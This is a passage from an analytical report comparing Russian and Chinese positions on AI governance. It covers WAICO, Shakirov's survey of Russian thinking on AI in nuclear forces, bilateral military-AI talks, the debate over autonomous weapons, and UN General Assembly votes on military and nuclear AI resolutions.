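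An association can belong to the network while its government belongs to WAICO, and Belarus, Cuba and Serbia are already represented in both. This is the best argument for seeing the two as complementary. Norov similarly told Xinhua that WAICO's strength lies in coordinating other models of governance, through compatible technical standards and mutual recognition of risk assessments, rather than replacing them. His friendly answer is unsurprising, since he now heads the Central Asian AI association and was speaking to a Chinese state agency. But Vedyakhin, who has a rival network to promote, also supports China's proposal for a global open-source AI ecosystem.

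The main argument for calling Russia a junior partner is that it has less weight than China. In *Moscow's Status Management vis-a-vis Beijing's Continued Rise* (2026), Nurullayev and Wedel argue that Russia strategically concedes this status at the UN while using disagreements on particular votes to keep some influence. They also cite research showing that Russia's engagement with UN development work brings diplomatic appeal but little investment, whereas China backs its diplomacy with trade and loans. The US European Command funded their study, which is a reason to check its conclusions but not to dismiss them.

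Nurullayev and Wedel report that Russia and China's agreement in General Assembly votes fell from 77% in 2018 to 67% in 2024. These figures cover votes on every subject, and the AI votes Nurullayev and Wedel discuss concern military uses. The decline also fits poorly with their argument that Russia is the junior partner, because one would expect a junior partner to follow more closely as it grows weaker. They explain the decline as Russia's way of keeping its distance, which may be right, but Russia may simply have disliked the resolutions. If both agreement and disagreement count as signs of junior status, voting figures can do little to test the argument.

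WAICO supports the first half of their argument better than the second, because Russia has shown little sign of keeping its distance from the organisation. The day after the signing, Oreshkin met the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, and called it "a major Chinese initiative benefiting the world", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with Russian Deputy Chief of Staff* (2026). Wang said that Russia's participation would contribute to the organisation's development. This is the host's account of a polite conversation, but RT (2026) reported on 18 November that the Russian government had issued a decree accepting the agreement.

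The two readings are compatible. The organisations do different things, and Russia loses little by joining both. But governments in Africa or Central Asia are likely to care more about an intergovernmental organisation backed by a treaty and Chinese resources than about a network of associations. If WAICO takes up Norov's idea of compatible standards, Russian companies may have to follow those standards to sell abroad. The Russian network would then be useful mainly for research contacts and for introducing Sberbank to customers.

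For comparison, Russia led the push for a UN treaty on cybercrime, a subject in Shakirov's own field. The effort dated from the 2010s, had Chinese support, and resulted in the UN Convention against Cybercrime. In an October 2025 post, Shakirov counted the convention's signatories, which included Russia, China, European countries, Brazil, Australia and many countries in Africa, Latin America and Asia. The post did not discuss AI or draw conclusions about relations between Russia and China.

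Still, the list suggests that Russia's role in the partnership depends on the subject. Russia had worked on information security at the UN for decades and could start a process that China then joined. In civil AI, China made the proposal and Russia signed. The Western signatures are harder to compare, because governments that distrust Moscow may still want other countries' help in obtaining electronic evidence, and they helped negotiate the convention's text. WAICO's benefits to them will depend much more on China.

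## Military and nuclear AI: consultations, votes and limits

WAICO and the new UN bodies on AI deal only with civilian uses, so Russia and China have to discuss military AI elsewhere. They have held two rounds of bilateral talks on it, and after the first the Russian foreign ministry described their approaches as close. But in December 2025 they did not vote the same way on any of three General Assembly resolutions about military AI.

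Shakirov's 2023 report predates the talks and these votes. It covers the use of AI in nuclear forces, the most sensitive part of the subject, and is by far his most detailed work on AI.

### Shakirov's survey of the Russian debate

In the survey, published by the European Leadership Network, Shakirov supplemented the journal articles with remarks by commanders and officials. The military specialists and international relations specialists who wrote the articles tend to worry about different things.

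Military authors mostly write about doing existing work faster. In 2015, authors at the academy that trains Russia's missile officers proposed automating the logistics of mobile intercontinental missiles. They aimed to cut decision time by a factor of 1.3 and to double the likelihood that an order gets through under nuclear or electronic attack. A 2018 proposal used a neural network to predict when parts of missile systems would fail, and its authors first tried the network on air-conditioning equipment. Shakirov's survey for the European Leadership Network also covers remote-controlled guns that guard missile bases and might one day use a neural network to tell friend from foe.

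Officers are more cautious about early warning. In March 2022 Russian radars detected a North Korean launch automatically, but staff analysed the missile's parameters before accepting that the launch was real. Colonel General Sergey Karakayev, who commands the missile forces, calls the system for sending launch orders automated but not automatic, because it still needs people to act. The analyst Dmitry Stefanovich considers a fully automated retaliatory strike technically feasible. He says humans remain in control for now, but leaders could consider handing the decision to machines if relations between the nuclear powers deteriorated quickly.

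International relations authors think more about what an opponent's AI could do to Russia. Some fear that American cruise missiles could fly in coordinated swarms at very low altitude and destroy Russian nuclear weapons on the ground. Vadim Kozyulin argued in 2018 that AI blurs the line between nuclear and conventional missions. Defence ministry researchers thought AI might either make deterrence completely stable or give one side an illusion of superiority and make unintended escalation more likely.

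Russian authors often describe military AI as an arms race led by the United States and China, with Russia trying to keep up. These authors want Russia to take "mirror measures" against American dominance.

Published articles can show what Russian specialists consider possible or wise, but not which systems the missile forces use. Officers who write in open journals also have good reason to leave out the most sensitive work.

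### Recommendations for five states

Shakirov ends with eight recommendations to the P5. The first is a glossary of AI terms, because he found that the lack of a common language complicates discussion within countries as well as between them. The five states already have a joint glossary of nuclear terms, which they could extend. He also suggests "fear-mapping", in which the states would list everything they fear, such as an AI error that starts a nuclear war, and then work out how to prevent each case.

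The non-interference proposal builds on Soviet-American arms control, in which each side promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means the other used to check compliance. In the summary published by the European Leadership Network, Shakirov asks whether states could extend this idea to AI in nuclear forces, for example by agreeing which targets are off-limits to cyberattacks. Such an agreement would be hard to verify, since a state that finds an intruder in its nuclear systems cannot easily tell spying from preparation for an attack.

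Shakirov also wants states to examine whether AI in auxiliary systems, such as the logistics and maintenance systems that the officers write about, could affect critical ones. For example, a commander who trusts a model's wrong prediction about spare-part failures may have fewer working missiles than he thinks. He recommends that states study the threat that conventional drones with AI pose to nuclear forces, look for uses of AI that make relations more stable, and learn from fields where safety audits are more mature. Finally, he wants regular meetings that include people who build AI.

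All eight recommendations address the five states together, and none proposes anything for Russia and China alone. This is partly because the project set out to find common ground among the P5 and the US State Department paid for it. Including all five also suits the subject, because a glossary or a promise of non-interference would be of limited use to Russia without the United States, whose forces worry Russian authors most.

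### How the Chinese debate compares

Alice Saltini's overview paper for the same project, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, finds that Russian and Chinese specialists both see uses for AI in early warning, surveillance and decision support, and that both think humans should have the final say on nuclear use. Saltini finds the same broad agreement in the other three states, however, so it hardly distinguishes Russia and China as a pair.

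Chinese analysts write that AI is still too immature to support nuclear decisions. They fear that it would shorten the time for decisions, rely on tampered data or help an enemy find and destroy the weapons China needs for retaliation. Russian authors also recognise risks, but are more inclined to treat military AI as a necessity because competitors are investing in it. Some want to build it into the whole command structure instead of using it for isolated tasks.

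Saltini links part of the difference to doctrine. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, so it should care most about detecting an attack and surviving it. Russia's doctrine allows first use in some circumstances and treats an attack on its nuclear command as possible grounds for a nuclear response. Russia therefore has a particular interest in systems that keep working after an attack. These are Saltini's inferences from doctrine, and she notes that China's nuclear build-up has led experts to question whether its promise will last.

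China's official position is close to one of Shakirov's proposals. Beijing holds that nuclear states should not use AI-enabled systems to strike one another's strategic assets. Shakirov's proposal is about interference with the AI inside nuclear systems rather than attacks that use AI, but a P5 discussion could easily cover both.

Saltini considers Russia even less transparent than China about the extent of human control. Her table of possible AI uses cites Chinese official sources on early warning, command and targeting, but only experts for Russia. Any comparison of the two governments' nuclear plans therefore relies largely on what their specialists are willing to publish.

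### Two rounds of talks

Officials from several agencies on each side met in Beijing on 1 February 2024 for Russian-Chinese talks on the military use of AI. According to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *On Russian-Chinese consultations regarding the use of AI technologies* (2024), they compared doctrines and initiatives and focused particularly on coordination in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS). The ministry said the meeting had confirmed the "proximity" of the two countries' approaches.

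China does not appear to have published its own account. In *Russia and China compare notes on ‘military use of artificial intelligence’*, a report for Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, Zhou relied on the Russian statement and noted that it did not name the officials involved. The judgement that the two countries' approaches are close is Russia's, though China may well agree.

The second round took place in Moscow on 20 November 2025. Konstantin Vorontsov, a deputy director of the Russian foreign ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, led the Russian delegation. Li Chijiang, a deputy head of the Chinese ministry's arms control department, led the Chinese delegation. They again discussed cooperation in the GGE. This time, TASS quoted the Russian ministry as reporting "a high level of mutual understanding". This is a slightly weaker claim than closeness, since governments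 can understand each other and still disagree. Neither ministry announced a joint proposal.

### Autonomous weapons

The GGE provides the best evidence that the approaches are close. In 2025 most states in the group wanted to remove the word "lethal" from its working description of autonomous weapons, so that the description would also cover weapons that injure people or damage objects. Russia, China, Israel and the United States insisted on keeping the word. The SIPRI yearbook chapter *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) attributes such disputes to states' interest in how many of their weapons a future agreement would cover.

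Gerald Mako notes in *No New Rules Needed* (2026), an article for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy at West Point, that both governments also prefer to keep the subject in the GGE. The group decides by consensus, so either Russia or China can block a result alone, whereas in the General Assembly each has one vote and no veto.

Russia's position on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is that a human must be responsible for the use of force, but each state decides how to exercise control, and existing law is enough. Under this position, a commander could exercise control by limiting a weapon's targets, area and time of operation, without approving each attack. Russia also argues that such weapons can comply with the laws of war better than people can because they are more precise and don't get tired.

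Mako thinks the war in Ukraine has discredited this last argument. He reports that short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, 120% more casualties than in 2024. The figures do not separate drones that use AI from those that do not, so they are weak evidence about the technology. They are stronger evidence against the claim that human control is a sufficient safeguard. Mako notes that Russian operators have deliberately attacked civilians with drones they steered by cable and could have called off at any moment.

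In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 80/57, which asks the GGE to complete the elements of an agreement on LAWS "with a view to future negotiations". Russia was one of six states that voted against it, and China was one of seven that abstained.

### The REAIM summits

China endorsed the Call to Action at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague in 2023, but not the Blueprint for Action in Seoul a year later or the Pathways to Action in A Coruña in February 2026. The United States endorsed the first two but refused the third. Only 40 of the 85 states present had endorsed the Pathways to Action when RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, published *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026).

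Russia has stayed out of the process and opposes it on principle. In *Statement by the Deputy Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Vorontsov (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that such summits meet without most UN members, including Russia. He accused their organisers of drafting standards "behind closed doors" and then presenting them to everyone else for approval.

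Neither country now supports REAIM's documents. China endorsed a text on the responsible use of military AI in 2023, whereas Russia objects to the whole concept.

### The votes on military and nuclear AI

The Netherlands and South Korea, which started REAIM, also sponsored resolution 80/58 on AI in the military domain. The resolution set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The General Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. Russia voted against, as did the United States, Israel, North Korea and Burundi.

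Bruun and colleagues do not list China among the five states that voted against the resolution or the five that abstained, so China either voted in favour or did not vote. It is much more likely to have voted in favour, since it took part in the votes on the other two resolutions the same day.

Russia explained its vote in committee on 6 November 2025 (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting*, 2025). It objected that the draft promoted "an exclusively Western approach", exaggerated the risks of AI and brought in human rights law. It also saw little point in paying for consultations in Geneva when the UN Disarmament Commission, an advisory body of all UN members, could hold the same discussion at no extra cost. China supported the draft, so it apparently found none of these objections decisive.

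The third resolution, 80/23, concerns AI in nuclear command and control. Shakirov drew attention to it on Bluesky on 28 October 2025, when it was still Mexico's draft L.56. Mexico presented the draft two days later and expected a vote the next morning, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported on 1 November that the committee had adopted it. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates the vote to 6 November, probably because he conflates it with the vote on the other AI draft. He also calls the resolution the Assembly's first attempt to deal with the risks of AI in nuclear command and control.

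The full Assembly adopted resolution 80/23 on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The non-binding resolution calls for human control over nuclear command systems that contain AI and urges the nuclear states to publish policies that affirm this. Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained.

Russia argued that the nuclear states should discuss the matter among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. The three Western powers complained that the text ignored the benefits AI could bring to nuclear command. According to RSIS, China's reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear states, which leaves open whether China shared the Russian objection, the Western one or both.

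China may have abstained on 80/23 to avoid voting against a principle it had accepted a year earlier. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Joe Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a vote in favour would have meant supporting a call to publish policies that China prefers to keep to itself.

| Subject | Russia | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of LAWS | Keep "lethal" | Keep "lethal" | Bruun and colleagues |
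| Preferred forum for LAWS | GGE | GGE | Lieber Institute |
| Resolution 80/57 on LAWS | Against | Abstained | Bruun and colleagues |
| REAIM Call to Action, 2023 | Outside the process | Endorsed | Vorontsov; RSIS |
| REAIM Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Outside the process | Did not endorse | Vorontsov; RSIS |
| REAIM Pathways to Action, 2026 | Outside the process | Did not endorse | Vorontsov; RSIS |
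| Resolution 80/58 on military AI | Against | Probably in favour | Bruun and colleagues |
| Resolution 80/23 on nuclear command | Against | Abstained | RSIS |

On all three resolutions Russia voted the same way as the United States and differently from China. The matching votes are little evidence of a partnership or shared policy between Moscow and Washington. The American delegation said that resolution 80/58 could lead to a global regime with centralised control over AI, while Russia feared that the West would write the rules.

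### Russia's working paper

In June 2026 Russia submitted a working paper to the Geneva exchanges, although it had voted against holding them. It did not object to an international dialogue on military AI, provided that governments ran it by consensus and that experts, companies and campaigners only advised. Russia wanted the Group of Governmental Experts to continue under a new mandate after 2026, and the Disarmament Commission to handle whatever the group did not cover. It rejected a new UN working group because the UN was short of money, and called the REAIM summits "destructive".

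Most of the argument concerns the word "responsible". Russia asks who would decide whether a state's use of AI is responsible, and by what criteria. It suspects that leading countries would write rules that suit themselves and use them to hold back others. The question is fair, and it may well persuade countries that have no part in writing export controls. But Russia's alternative hardly answers it either, because it leaves each state to judge its own human control of AI.

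The paper is also inconsistent about reliability. Russia considers it inappropriate to bring "reliability, explainability and traceability" into the discussion, because these categories are subjective and not legal. A few pages later, the paper lists greater reliability among the ways to keep AI weapons under human control.

Shakirov had recommended nearly the opposite, that the nuclear states learn from AI audits in other fields how to make systems more transparent and interpretable. He and the foreign ministry agree that the lack of common terms is a problem. He proposed starting with a glossary, while the ministry treats the missing definitions as a reason to postpone any talk of restrictions.

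Russia's position overlaps more with Shakirov's on the forum for talks. Its objection to 80/23, that the nuclear states should talk first, is compatible with his call for regular P5 exchanges. However, the 2026 paper does not discuss nuclear command, so it does not contribute to starting such talks.

### Substance or tactics

Russia and China seem to differ mostly in tactics on nuclear command. Neither supported 80/23, neither discloses much about its systems, and specialists in both countries agree that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. By abstaining, China avoided a public quarrel with the 118 states in favour, many of them developing countries whose support it seeks in civil AI. Russia seems less concerned about such a quarrel.

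The difference over LAWS is harder to classify. Russia and China both defend the GGE and the word "lethal", which would keep any agreement narrow and give each of them a veto over it. Yet China's abstention on resolution 80/57 leaves it freer to join negotiations later. Russia is using semi-autonomous weapons in a war and has more to lose from new rules in the near term, so the two governments could still disagree if the GGE produced a draft treaty.

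Resolution 80/58 is the best evidence of a substantive disagreement between Russia and China. Russia opposed the resolution's central concept, its attention to risk and the meeting it created, and repeated most of these objections in 2026. If China did vote in favour, it accepted a UN discussion on terms that Russia considers Western. China may have judged that three days of informal talks were harmless, but it was still willing to let them go ahead, while Russia tried to stop them.
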